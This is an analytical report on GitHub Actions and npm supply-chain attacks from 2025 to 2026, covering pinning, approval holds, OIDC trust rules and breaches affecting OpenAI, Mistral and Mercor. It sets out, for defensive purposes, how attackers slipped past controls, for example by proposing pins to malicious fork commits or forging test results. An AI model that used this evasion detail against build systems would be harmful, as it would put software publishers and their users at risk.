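Owners are slow to revoke stolen secrets, so it helps more to stop hostile code before it can read them. Since August 2025, GitHub has introduced three controls that can do this. A company can require its workflows to pin every action to a commit SHA, a publisher can issue immutable releases, and GitHub holds suspicious workflow runs until someone approves them. Pinning would have protected most users of tj-actions/changed-files, and the hold has stopped many planted workflows in public repositories. Probably none of the three would have kept the attackers out of TanStack's release job.

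### Who has to switch each control on

Anyone who writes a workflow can pin the actions in it, but a colleague who later adds an action by its tag exposes the company again. GitHub (2025) therefore gave administrators a setting that makes any workflow fail if it uses an action that isn't pinned to a full commit SHA. A company with hundreds of old workflows has to convert them before turning the setting on or accept broken builds. The setting does not restrict local actions, whose code is already on the runner.

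The same update lets administrators block a particular action, or one version of it, and the block overrides any rule that would allow it. In March 2025, StepSecurity confirmed the tj-actions compromise about 21 hours before GitHub removed the action. With this feature, an administrator who heard the warning could have blocked the action during that time without editing each workflow. Any secrets already in the logs would still have needed replacing.

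Only the publisher can make a release immutable. After that, nobody can change or delete its files or its tag, so users can safely refer to a readable version number instead of a 40-character hash. GitHub also provides an attestation that lets users check that the files are the ones originally published. As with TanStack's attestations, this does not prove that the files were safe when they were published.

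Many publishers also offer a floating tag, such as v4, which they move to each new release so that users get fixes automatically. Because this tag has to move, it cannot be immutable. A workflow that calls v4 therefore remains at risk even if every release is immutable. Its author has to name an exact version to benefit from immutable releases.

The approval hold needs no configuration. On 28 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would hold any workflow run it identified as potentially malicious in a public repository. The run starts only if a collaborator with write access approves it while logged in to the website. An attacker who plants a workflow usually has a token with write access, and without the login requirement could use it to approve the run. An attacker who had stolen a collaborator's browser session, as the CircleCI intruder stole an engineer's, might still be able to approve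 it. The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server.

### Each control against each attack

The tj-actions attack came before all three controls, and the Trivy and TanStack attacks came before the hold, so most of the table is a judgement of what would have happened if every user or publisher had used the control. Only the planted workflows of August 2026 and later tested the hold in practice.

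| Attack | Pinning | Immutable releases | Approval hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Stopped for users who had pinned a clean commit, because moving a tag does not change a pin | Partly stopped: exact version tags could not have moved, but floating tags could | Probably not stopped: the users' own workflow files had not changed |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Partly stopped: pins were safe from the moved tags, but not from the malicious release of the scanner | Partly stopped: existing versions could not have changed, but the attackers could still have published a new one | Probably not stopped, for the same reason as tj-actions |
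| TanStack, May 2026 | Partly stopped: exact package versions protected users, but pinned actions would not have protected TanStack | Not stopped: the attackers published new versions on npm | Probably not stopped: a maintainer's genuine merge started the release |
| Planted workflows, 2025 and 2026 | Not stopped: the workflow can consist of plain commands and call no outside action | Not stopped: the attackers did not need to alter a release | Partly stopped: many public runs were held, but some ran, and private repositories had no protection |

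Immutable releases would have suited Trivy's GitHub action better than they would have suited tj-actions, because the Trivy attackers moved many tags, including those for exact versions going back years. They left only 0.35.0 alone. If Aqua had published that release as immutable, the attackers could not have moved its tag, but they may have had another reason for leaving it.

In the TanStack attack, a project that had pinned the exact versions of its npm packages would not have installed the malicious ones until somebody updated it. Pinning actions would not have protected TanStack itself, because the attack did not require an action to change. TanStack ran an outsider's code from a pull request and then loaded that outsider's files from a shared cache.

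A company cannot rely on the pinning policy alone, as the simplest planted workflows show. Gheist's original workflow contained one job, which ran commands to print the repository's secrets. The attackers gave the job's own GitHub token no permissions because they didn't need it. Restricting the token doesn't prevent the job from reading stored secrets.

### How a pinned action can still run new code

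A pin locks the code of the action that a workflow names, but that action may call another one by its tag. The tj-actions project could have pinned tj-actions/eslint-changed-files and still have lost its bot's token, because that action called the compromised reviewdog/action-setup. To fix this, the user of an action has to either persuade its publisher to pin the inner action or maintain their own copy.

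GitHub did not explain in its 2025 announcement whether the pinning policy also checks these inner actions. If it does not, a workflow can pass the check and still run unpinned code. If it does, the workflow fails until the publisher pins them, which is safer but leaves the user without a working build. GitHub's 2026 roadmap includes dependency locking for workflows, which could help if the lock records the inner actions too.

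An action can also download a program while it runs, as Codecov's does by default. In the Trivy breach, a pinned action that installed the newest scanner could have fetched the malicious release. To prevent this, the user has to pin the program to an exact version too and, ideally, check its hash. Commands in a workflow need the same precautions, because the pinning policy applies only to actions and would not stop a command that installs the newest version of an npm package.

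A pin can point to hostile code. Suppose a bot that kept a team's pins current had looked up the latest version of changed-files on the evening of 14 March 2025. It would have found the attackers' commit behind the tag and proposed pinning to that commit's SHA. If the team had accepted, the workflow would have kept requesting the hostile commit for as long as GitHub made it available, even after the tag was restored the next day.

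An outsider could also propose a bad pin on purpose. GitHub makes a fork's commits available under the original project's name, which the reviewdog attackers exploited. Somebody could fork GitHub's own actions/checkout, which fetches a repository's code for a job, add hostile code, and send another project a pull request that pins actions/checkout to the hostile commit. The reviewer would see a trusted name followed by 40 characters that don't show where the commit came from. The pinning policy would accept the pin because it checks for a full SHA, so the reviewer would need to check that the commit belongs to one of actions/checkout's own releases. In the discussion of GitHub's 2026 roadmap, a user raised this problem and asked the company to stop treating fork commits as part of the original project.

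### The security fixes that pins keep out

Pinning also keeps out good changes, such as version 7 of actions/checkout, which GitHub released in June 2026. By default, this version blocks workflows that use pull_request_target from fetching an outsider's unreviewed code. GitHub had introduced that trigger in 2020, and attackers had repeatedly abused it.

GitHub then added the same protection to older versions. It had planned to do so on 16 July but postponed the change, which took effect on 20 July, according to Main Branch, a developer newsletter. Workflows that called a floating tag such as v4 got the protection automatically, but those pinned to a SHA did not. Until somebody updated the pin, a project that had followed GitHub's advice to pin could therefore remain vulnerable to the kind of attack used to steal a SpotBugs maintainer's token.

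A team that reviews its pins every 90 days waits an average of 45 days for such a fix, assuming the fix comes out at a random time. If a bot proposes each new version seven days after its release and the team accepts it the same day, the wait is always a week.

A short delay can help, because people often discover malicious versions quickly. Ose and Steindler (2026), in *阻断针对npm和GitHub Actions的供应链攻击*, a Chinese version of a post on GitHub's blog, list a cooldown that makes Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, wait before proposing version updates. A one-week wait would have avoided the bad versions of Axios, which were available for about three hours, and of the TanStack packages, which an outsider reported after about half an hour. The tag changes at tj-actions and trivy-action also lasted less than a week.

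If everybody waited, fewer users would find problems in new versions, but security companies would still examine the releases and watch what builds do. An urgent security fix is a better reason not to wait. If attackers are already exploiting the old version, waiting a week for the new one could do more harm than installing it at once.

### How many users had pinned?

The tj-actions attack provides only a loose upper limit on how much pinning prevented. Endor Labs found 614 public repositories that ran changed-files during a 22-hour period, of which 396 did not print secrets in their logs. Pinning could have protected at most those 396, or 64% of the total.

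The actual share was probably lower. Some projects escaped without pinning, because the first hour of that period came before the attackers had moved all the tags and because the hostile code did not work on Mac or Windows runners. The count also covers the users of one action in March 2025, five months before GitHub offered a setting to enforce pinning, so we can't tell from it whether that setting persuaded more companies to pin.

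A high pinning rate can be misleading if it counts individual references to actions, because an attacker needs only one unpinned action in a workflow. If a workflow calls eight actions and each independently has an 80% chance of being pinned, the chance that all eight are pinned is only about 17% (0.8⁸). In reality, a team that pins one action is more likely to pin the rest, so the share of fully pinned workflows would be higher than 17%, but it could still be far below 80%.

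### What the approval hold stopped

The best evidence for the approval hold comes from the Gheist campaign, which began seven weeks after GitHub introduced the hold. In *Gheist*, Wiz's report on the campaign, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) found that every public run they checked was still waiting for approval. The attackers tried several versions of their workflow, and the hold caught them all.

The version the attackers released on 19 October could have done more damage than the original because it added a job for self-hosted runners, apparently only in repositories that used such a runner. The job was written to search the machine for 31 kinds of token, including keys for Anthropic and Hugging Face, and to try to obtain the machine's own cloud credentials. It had bugs and would have missed some of what it was looking for. The job never started in public repositories, so the approval hold protected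 the companies' machines as well as the secrets stored with GitHub.

The workflows ran in private repositories. McCarthy and Ramati saw the attackers switch between the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes, and copy private code before planting the workflow. Hours later, somebody used cloud credentials from the same organisation to list the contents of its AWS Secrets Manager, a separate secrets store. The approval hold could not have prevented any of this. It would do little to protect an AI company that deploys its models from private repositories.

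The GhostAction campaign allows a rough comparison of thefts before and after the approval hold. In September 2025, before the hold, the attackers took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. When the campaign returned in August and September 2026, GitHub's approval controls stopped most of the runs. ENTER.CO reports that the attackers still took 26 secrets from 13 repositories, less than 2% of the 772 that GitGuardian counted as affected.

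The hold probably caused much of that drop, but not necessarily all of it. Some of the repositories had also been victims in 2025, and their owners may have removed the secrets since then. It is unclear how the 26 secrets leaked. GitHub may have failed to recognise some of the workflows, or a collaborator may have approved them.

The attackers had more success on 8 October, when they used a new version of the workflow. That day and the next, they tried to take 3,174 secrets from repositories belonging to about 3,000 users and organisations. Nobody knows how many they obtained, but Socket confirmed that the workflow had run in some of the repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*. GitHub began blocking the new version on 9 October, and GitGuardian found that further waves on 10 and 12 October took nothing. GitHub's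 controls therefore seem to work well once the company recognises a workflow, but they may miss the first runs of a new one.

The wfx-loot campaign in November is the strongest evidence against relying on the hold. More than three months after GitHub introduced the hold, the malicious code ran and exposed credentials in about 1,970 confirmed public cases, according to Cybernews. The attackers typically reversed their change within a minute, which would have left a collaborator very little time to approve a held run. GitHub therefore probably never held most of these runs.

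The wfx-loot attackers may have avoided the hold partly because they did not always add a new workflow. They also edited existing workflows or attached their script to npm's installation process, which might leave the workflow file unchanged. Gheist had planted a file with the same name in every repository, which is easy to recognise. GitHub has not published how it decides that a run is suspicious, so outsiders cannot test this explanation.

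Help Net Security adds that the wfx-loot script could also get past branch protection by forging passing test results. Branch protection lets a project require successful tests before anyone merges a change. A program with a stolen token can fake a test result, which is another reason to require approval from a logged-in person.

An approval hold still depends on the reviewer making the right decision. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that owners need to decide who reviews a held run and what evidence to require. Gheist's commits carried the name of the token's owner and a routine message about configuration, so a busy reviewer might approve one thinking it came from a colleague. Asking the colleague whether they had made the change would be safer.

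### Changes that fit the other attacks better

GitHub's other recent changes would have done more to protect TanStack. Ose and Steindler report that GitHub now gives untrusted workflows read-only access to the cache, which would have stopped the attackers from passing their files to the release job. The new default in actions/checkout might have stopped them earlier, if TanStack's workflow used that action to fetch the outsider's code and the project had not pinned an old version of it.

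The checkout change would not have helped Nx in August 2025, because the attackers put their command in a pull request's title and the workflow did not need to fetch their code. An organisation can now address both cases with GitHub's workflow execution policies, which restrict who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. If it forbids pull_request_target, neither kind of attack can begin that way, but it has to find another method for jobs that legitimately need the trigger, such as labelling pull requests from strangers. These policies do less against a planted workflow, because the attacker is using the account of somebody who may be allowed to start it.

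Staged publishing on npm holds a new version until it receives an additional approval and passes a two-factor check. A worm that relies on stolen publishing tokens, like Shai-Hulud, could not spread through packages that use staged publishing unless a person approved the new versions. At TanStack, the malicious packages would have waited for a maintainer's approval instead of reaching users within minutes. But the release followed a genuine merge, so a maintainer who was expecting new versions could have approved them without inspecting their contents.

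npm also makes a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours after somebody changes its email address or uses a recovery code for two-factor authentication. The Axios attacker changed the maintainer's email address after taking over the account. Under this rule, that change would have prevented the attacker from publishing for three days and given the real maintainer time to notice. An attacker who knows the rule could leave the address alone, although the maintainer would then keep receiving npm's emails about the account.

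## How can a customer make a breached build service yield little?

GitHub's approval hold let many of the wfx-loot runs through, and customers could not keep an intruder out of CircleCI's databases. A careful customer therefore assumes that the build service, or a component running on it, is already hostile, and limits what an attacker could get there. OIDC federation usually helps most, because it removes long-lived cloud keys from the service's store.

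### How a job gets a cloud credential without a stored key

Suppose a company uses GitHub Actions to deploy an online shop to AWS. It creates an AWS role with the permissions that a deployment needs, and a trust rule that describes which jobs may take on the role. Each deployment then goes through four steps:

1. The job asks GitHub for proof of its identity. GitHub agrees only if the workflow has given the job a permission called id-token.
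2. GitHub issues a signed token containing claims, which are statements about the job such as its repository, branch, environment and trigger. Changing a claim would invalidate the signature.
3. The job sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature and expiry time and compares the claims with the trust rule.
4. If everything matches, AWS returns a credential with the role's permissions, which typically expires after an hour.

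With OpenID Connect federation, a build job exchanges a short-lived token for a cloud credential, and neither needs to stay in the build service's store. The sample token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. CircleCI recommended federation to its customers after its own breach. If eight of a customer's 12 stored secrets were cloud keys, federation would leave an intruder with the other four. Those might include database passwords, because federation works only with systems that accept it.

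Federation also makes the customer depend on the key the service uses to sign these tokens. An intruder who stole that key could impersonate any customer's jobs until the service replaced it, but a service can replace one signing key much faster than thousands of customers can replace their own keys. CircleCI's report mentions no such theft, though the intruder in that breach did extract other keys from a running process.

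### A rule for the whole company or for one branch

The trust rule determines how many jobs an attacker could use to get the credential. Suppose the company has 200 repositories and 150 developers, each of whom can write to at least one repository. An organisation-wide rule accepts any job from all 200 repositories. A narrower rule accepts only jobs in the shop's repository that run from the main branch and use the "production" environment.

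| Job requesting the credential | Organisation-wide rule | Branch and environment rule |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's release job on the main branch | Accepted | Accepted |
| A planted workflow on a new branch of the shop's repository | Accepted | Refused |
| A planted workflow in a forgotten test repository | Accepted | Refused |
| Hostile code inside the shop's release job | Accepted | Accepted |

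BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* warns that under an organisation-wide rule, any member who can write to one repository can run a workflow that takes on the role. A token stolen from any of the 150 developers would therefore be enough to do this. Under the narrower rule, the thief has to get a change into the shop's main branch, where the company can require a colleague's approval. This protection depends on the approval requirement, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Megalodon attackers targeted repositories with weak branch protection.

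For years, AWS customers could not write the narrower rule directly. They relied on the subject, a single claim that summarises the job. The subject names the environment if the job uses one and can name the branch only if it doesn't. A rule based on the subject alone therefore could not require both, as the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod points out. Since February 2026, AWS has let customers test some of GitHub's and CircleCI's claims separately (AWS, 2026). A company can also use GitHub's own settings to restrict which branches may use an environment, as GitHub recommends.

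Older rules can be dangerously loose. According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS refuses to create or edit a GitHub rule that tests neither the subject nor the workflow, but it does not check existing rules. An organisation-wide rule should pass, since it tests the subject. If a company gave up its GitHub name, a stranger who registered it could produce the same subject. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have permanent ID numbers in the subject to prevent this, but most older ones have them only if the owner opts in.

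A customer can also limit what the role is allowed to do, because a narrow trust rule only restricts which jobs can use it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a group Google calls UNC6426 used a GitHub token stolen in the Nx attack to exploit a company's OIDC trust between GitHub and AWS. The group created a new administrator role, copied the company's files and destroyed data in its live systems. Malpedia's *UNC6426* attributes the group's access to excessive permissions on the role that GitHub's jobs used, and says the group had full administrator rights in under 72 hours. The attackers could not have used that role to create the administrator role if it had lacked permission to create roles. But engineers have to work out which permissions each deployment needs, and a missing one breaks the release.

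### Hostile code in an authorised job

GitHub gives the whole job the ability to request an identity token, so a hostile step can make the same request as the deployment step. The resulting token lists the right repository, branch and environment, so it passes AWS's checks on them. The TanStack attackers took the token from the runner's memory, and NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that they had not modified the publishing workflow.

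The credential's short life helps little here, because a program needs only minutes to copy data or create another way in. It does prevent a thief from saving the credential for later, as thieves could with the cloud keys that still worked a month after the November 2025 npm worm.

An attacker who controls an authorised person's computer may not need to tamper with the job. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) describes how the Axios attacker posed as a company, persuaded the maintainer to install malware and stole his active browser sessions. It argues that trusted publishing would have certified the malicious release as genuine, because the attacker was acting as the real maintainer. That argument assumes one maintainer could publish a release alone. The newsletter also proposes requiring a second maintainer's approval for the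 most popular packages, which would have forced the attacker to deceive or infect someone else.

### Separate jobs for testing, building and releasing

NSA and CISA recommend separating people's duties so that developers who submit code cannot also change the build environment. A company can apply the same principle to its automated jobs. Tests run a lot of outside code and seldom need production credentials, so the test job can run without any. Alex Gaynor's project avoided losing secrets to the altered Codecov script this way. A second job can build the package, also without credentials, and a third can publish the finished file without installing dependencies or running the project's code.

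At TanStack, this arrangement would have stopped the attackers from taking the publishing identity, because the poisoned cache would have put their code only in the build job. The code could still have altered the package before the publishing job received it. The project's failed tests would have prevented publication, but a more careful attacker might have succeeded. Separate jobs also take longer, since each starts on a new machine and repeats some of the setup.

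A company can also move its signing key out of the build service. NSA and CISA, which refer to *Security Considerations for Code Signing* from the US standards agency NIST, warn that a compromised signing identity undermines trust in new releases. If the key is kept in separate hardware, the build service can send that hardware a hash of each release to sign but cannot copy the key. Had HashiCorp done this, its build job would have held no private signing key for the Codecov script to collect in 2021.

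Hostile code could still submit a poisoned release for signing, so the signing system needs to compare the release with a separately built copy or wait for a person to approve it. This slows releases, and somebody has to be available when the company needs an urgent fix.

### Limiting where a runner can connect

NSA and CISA advised companies in 2023 to block connections to known malicious addresses. Such blocking would have done little to stop most of these attacks, because the attackers used new servers or ordinary websites. An allowlist is stricter because it lets a runner contact only the addresses its jobs need.

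GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its roadmap that secrets leak through unrestricted network access. *What's Coming to GitHub Actions*, a summary of the roadmap, describes a planned firewall for GitHub's hosted runners. Companies would first monitor their runners' connections and then enforce an allowlist. A public preview is due between late September and late December 2026. StepSecurity's Harden-Runner can already block connections, and has done so on hosted Mac and Windows runners since July.

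Kurmi (2026), announcing that change in *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners*, argued that the past year's most damaging GitHub Actions attacks all relied on an outbound connection to send out stolen secrets. But several attacks sent the secrets to GitHub itself, which a GitHub job normally has to reach.

| Attack | Where the secrets went | Would an allowlist have stopped the theft? |
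|---|---|---|
| Codecov, 2021 | The attacker's server | Yes |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Job logs on GitHub | Yes, if the list excluded the address that supplied the memory-searching script |
| Nx, August 2025 | Public GitHub repositories | Probably not |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Public GitHub repositories | Probably not |
| Trivy, March 2026 | A server with a name like Aqua's | Probably, if the list used exact names |
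| Gheist, September 2026 | Job logs on GitHub | No |

The first Shai-Hulud worm, in September 2025, sent credentials to an endpoint the attackers controlled, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). An allowlist would have blocked that traffic, but it would not have stopped the worm from spreading through infected packages, because the worm also used GitHub and npm.

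An allowlist takes work to maintain because a build fails whenever a supplier starts using a new download address. Monitoring traffic before enforcing the list reduces these failures, but if hostile code is already running during that period, somebody may add its server to the list. A filter on the runner itself is weaker than one on the surrounding network because hostile code with administrator rights can try to switch it off.

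### Waiting before accepting new packages

CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) advises companies to wait at least three hours before downloading a new package. In the Axios attack, if the attacker published the first bad version at 00:21 UTC, the wait would have ended at 03:21, just one minute after the attack window closed. The wait would also have kept the Nx contributor from installing a poisoned TanStack package 77 minutes after its release.

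A three-hour wait would have been too short for the Nx attack of August 2025, when some malicious versions stayed up for nearly twelve hours. A 24-hour wait would have covered all three cases. It would delay new features and fixes by a day, unless the company makes exceptions for urgent ones.

According to Adventures in Nodeland, pnpm has supported a waiting period for packages since version 10.16.0 and npm since 11.11.0. A company has to make sure every laptop and runner uses a version that supports it. OpenAI cited an unpinned tag and the lack of a waiting period when it explained how one of its build jobs had downloaded the malicious Axios. A waiting period for packages would not have protected users of tj-actions, who needed to pin the action instead.

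### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real key but opens nothing, and any attempt to use it alerts the owner. Because no legitimate program uses it, an alarm usually means someone has stolen it, although a curious colleague may occasionally try it.

A decoy can reveal only thefts from the places where the customer puts it. A decoy kept only in the service's store could expose a breach like CircleCI's, but a tampered component could not steal it unless the customer also gave the decoy to a job. Using a different decoy in each place would let the customer tell where the theft happened.

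If the attacker in the European Commission case had found and tested a decoy on the day of the theft, the alarm would have given the Commission five more days to respond.

Using several decoys makes a thief more likely to try one. If a thief steals 12 real credentials and one decoy, and tries five of the 13 at random, the chance of trying the decoy is 38%. With three decoys among 15 credentials, the chance of trying at least one rises to 74%. But a thief who knows which credential to use, or recognises the decoys, may never set off an alarm. Decoys are easy to create, but somebody has to respond quickly to the alarm, and the thief may have used a real credential first.

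### Hosted or self-hosted runners

A company that supplies its own runners controls the machines and the network around them. It can keep some credentials on that network rather than in a store like the one the CircleCI intruder copied, and it can enforce an allowlist with its own firewall. CircleCI recommends self-hosted runners for jobs with privileged access. But the build service still sends the runner its jobs, so an intruder who can start jobs may be able to use those credentials even though they aren't in the store.

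Self-hosted runners can also make an infection worse. If a persistent runner handles 40 jobs a day and hostile code stays on it for five days, the code could read the secrets of up to 200 jobs. It would get only one job's secrets on a hosted runner that GitHub discards after each job. If the self-hosted runner is on the main company network, the code may also be able to reach internal systems. NSA and CISA recommend separating networks to limit such spread, and destroying temporary machines after each pipeline run.

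A company can combine the advantages by creating a new machine for each job on a restricted part of its own network. This takes more work than using hosted runners, because the company has to keep the machine images up to date and have enough machines for busy times. The company also needs to check for runners it did not create. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack in which compromised npm packages installed a GitHub runner on victims' systems so that the attackers could keep their access.

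## How far have these breaches reached into AI companies?

OpenAI disclosed two incidents connected with the campaigns of 2026, and the French AI company Mistral disclosed one. Attackers also broke into Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They took credentials, apparently some code, and information about how the labs work. None of the companies reported a theft of model weights.

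### PyTorch and Ultralytics, before the large campaigns

Persistent self-hosted runners had already put PyTorch at risk in 2023. Many companies use this free library to train and run their AI models. That August, the researchers Adnan Khan, who later warned about changed-files, and John Stawinski corrected a small error in PyTorch's documentation. After the project accepted the correction, GitHub treated the correction's author as a returning contributor, whose pull requests could start jobs on PyTorch's own runners without a maintainer's approval.

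The researchers' code stayed on a runner after their job ended and collected credentials from later jobs. Some of those credentials would have let them publish altered versions of PyTorch, though they altered nothing. They reported the problem to Meta, which created the library, and described the attack publicly in January 2024. An altered release could have reached the machines that train models, which have to load the weights into memory. The demonstration therefore came closer to the weights than most of the real attacks that followed.

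In December 2024, criminals attacked Ultralytics, which makes widely used image-recognition software. They put a command in a branch name and used it to poison the cache that the project's release job read. Two official releases then contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. A few days later, the attackers published two more bad versions with a PyPI token that the project had not revoked. The Nx attackers later put a command in a pull request's title in much the same way, and the cache technique reappeared at TanStack 17 months after the Ultralytics attack.

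### OpenAI's app-signing workflow

On 31 March 2026, while the altered version of Axios was on npm, a GitHub Actions workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the company used this workflow in signing its Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop, the coding tool Codex and the web browser Atlas.

The workflow had access to a signing certificate and notarization credentials. A Mac developer signs an app to show who made it, then submits it for notarization, in which Apple scans the app and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks downloaded apps that lack this approval. Anyone who stole both the certificate and the credentials could have tried to pass off a malicious program as ChatGPT.

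OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely" not taken the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and other unspecified factors. Presumably the malware started while the job was installing packages, before the certificate was available. That would make theft less likely but not rule it out, because the backdoor could have kept running during the later steps. OpenAI did not publish the times, so outsiders can't check how long after the malware ran the certificate arrived.

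The company treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It issued a new one, rebuilt its apps and worked with Apple to block further notarization under the old one. It waited until 8 May to revoke the old certificate completely, because that could also stop people from installing genuine older versions of its apps.

OpenAI also reviewed every notarization made with the old certificate and found only ones it had expected. This is better evidence than most victims of these breaches have, because getting Apple's approval for a fake app would have left a record. The review would not show a program that a thief signed but never submitted to Apple, but users would have had to override a macOS warning to run it.

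OpenAI traced the incident to a misconfigured workflow that called an action by a floating tag instead of a commit SHA and had no waiting period for new packages. The missing waiting period was probably the more important mistake, because a one-day wait would have kept out the new version of Axios, while pinning the action might not have.

### Two employee devices, six weeks later

After the Axios incident, OpenAI moved faster to introduce waiting periods for new packages and software that checks where they come from. The phased rollout was still under way when attackers published the malicious TanStack packages on 11 May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the malware reached two employees' devices. Neither had the new settings, which would have prevented the download.

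The malware then used the two employees' access to get into some of OpenAI's internal source code repositories. OpenAI said the malware took "only limited credential material" from them and that no other information or code was affected. The repositories contained signing certificates, and OpenAI listed its keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android among those affected. It therefore had to replace its Mac certificate. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) noted that this was the second replacement in two months, so the certificate at risk in May was apparently the one OpenAI had issued after the Axios breach.

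OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code. It again gave Mac users about a month to update, until 12 June, and said it would revoke the old certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or its intellectual property, or that they had altered its software. Neither of its two notices mentions model weights, though "intellectual property" would presumably include them. OpenAI also said it had not identified any misuse of the stolen credentials. Two days is a short time to find misuse, given that other thieves used tokens from the Trivy breach about six months later. But OpenAI had already replaced the credentials, so a thief could have used one later only if the company had missed it.

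OpenAI's statement that no other code was affected is harder to assess. The malware could access the repositories, and OpenAI did not explain how it determined that only credentials were stolen. The claim does fit how the TanStack malware behaved elsewhere, since it was built to look for keys and tokens. OpenAI also did not say what the stolen credentials gave access to or, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, which TanStack package its employees had installed. The Next Web thought OpenAI was deliberately distinguishing its corporate systems, where the breach happened, from its products. If a technical barrier separates the two, that is the most important fact in the notice for anyone worried about the weights, but OpenAI did not describe one.

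OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm in both the Axios and TanStack incidents, but did not name the firm or publish its findings in either notice. SecurityWeek's report on Axios and The Hacker News' report on TanStack relied on OpenAI's account, so they do not independently confirm it. Outsiders can check that OpenAI's apps now carry a new certificate, but they would need its internal logs to tell whether anyone touched its intellectual property.

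### Mistral's advisory and the files for sale

The TanStack attack also reached Mistral and, through it, Mistral's customers. The worm published infected versions of Mistral's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. Mistral (2026) traced this to one developer's device and said the attack had not affected its "global infrastructure". It closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the attack.

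The infected npm packages went up at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), and stayed available for a little over two hours. They did no damage because the code meant to start the malware referred to a missing file. But the infected Python package, which was available on PyPI for about three hours, began collecting credentials on Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it. Mistral did not report how many customers installed it.

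TeamPCP then offered to sell about five gigabytes of what it said were Mistral's internal repositories for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group said they contained code for training, fine-tuning, testing, delivering and running models. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a "codebase management system", which its advisory does not mention. The company said the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

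Mistral's two statements are compatible if it does not count the codebase system as part of its global infrastructure. People who read only the advisory would still have got a milder impression of the breach. TeamPCP had a reason to make the files sound valuable, and Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence at the time that the files were genuine.

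Even if the group's description is accurate, it refers to code, not weights. Code for delivering models could still help a thief, because it might show where a company stores its weights and which credentials give access to them. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so secrecy matters only for the others.

### What Mercor's breach revealed about the labs

An attacker can also learn about a lab from its suppliers. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce data that improves AI models. Its instructions and datasets could show which skills a lab is trying to teach its next model and how.

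Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI, told Nolan (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack of March 2026. LAPSUS$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan also described unconfirmed reports that the breach had compromised customers' datasets and information about their secret projects.

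The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported on 4 April that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. These reactions do not prove that any lab's data leaked, since a cautious customer would do the same before knowing whether it had been affected.

The Mercor breach exposed contractors' passports and video interviews used to verify their identities. According to Hartman, more than 30,000 contractors might be affected, while The Next Web reported that one class action involved more than 40,000 people. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

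Later that month, reports suggested that the leak had also exposed information about Anthropic. A small group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had guessed the model's online location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor. According to Tom's Hardware, this knowledge included the names Anthropic had given earlier models and the way it organised its files.

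If Bloomberg's account is right, the poisoning of the security scanner Trivy in March helped unauthorized users reach a restricted AI model in April. The Trivy attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing token, the poisoned LiteLLM led to the breach at Mercor, and Mercor's data helped the group find the model. The last link is the weakest. The group used leaked information rather than a stolen password, and it also needed one member's access as a contractor. It might have guessed the model's location without Mercor's data.

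Using a model in this way is very different from stealing its weights. The group could send Mythos questions and read its answers, but the weights stayed on the servers that ran it. Anthropic could end the access by changing the settings there, which it could not do with a stolen copy. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

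### The companies in the LiteLLM archive

Mercor was one of many victims of the poisoned LiteLLM versions, which were available for only about 40 minutes. In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data that they had collected. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the archive contained 433,909 files, and that Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from CI/CD runners to 2,488 corporate domains. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he had confirmed with several victims that the data was genuine.

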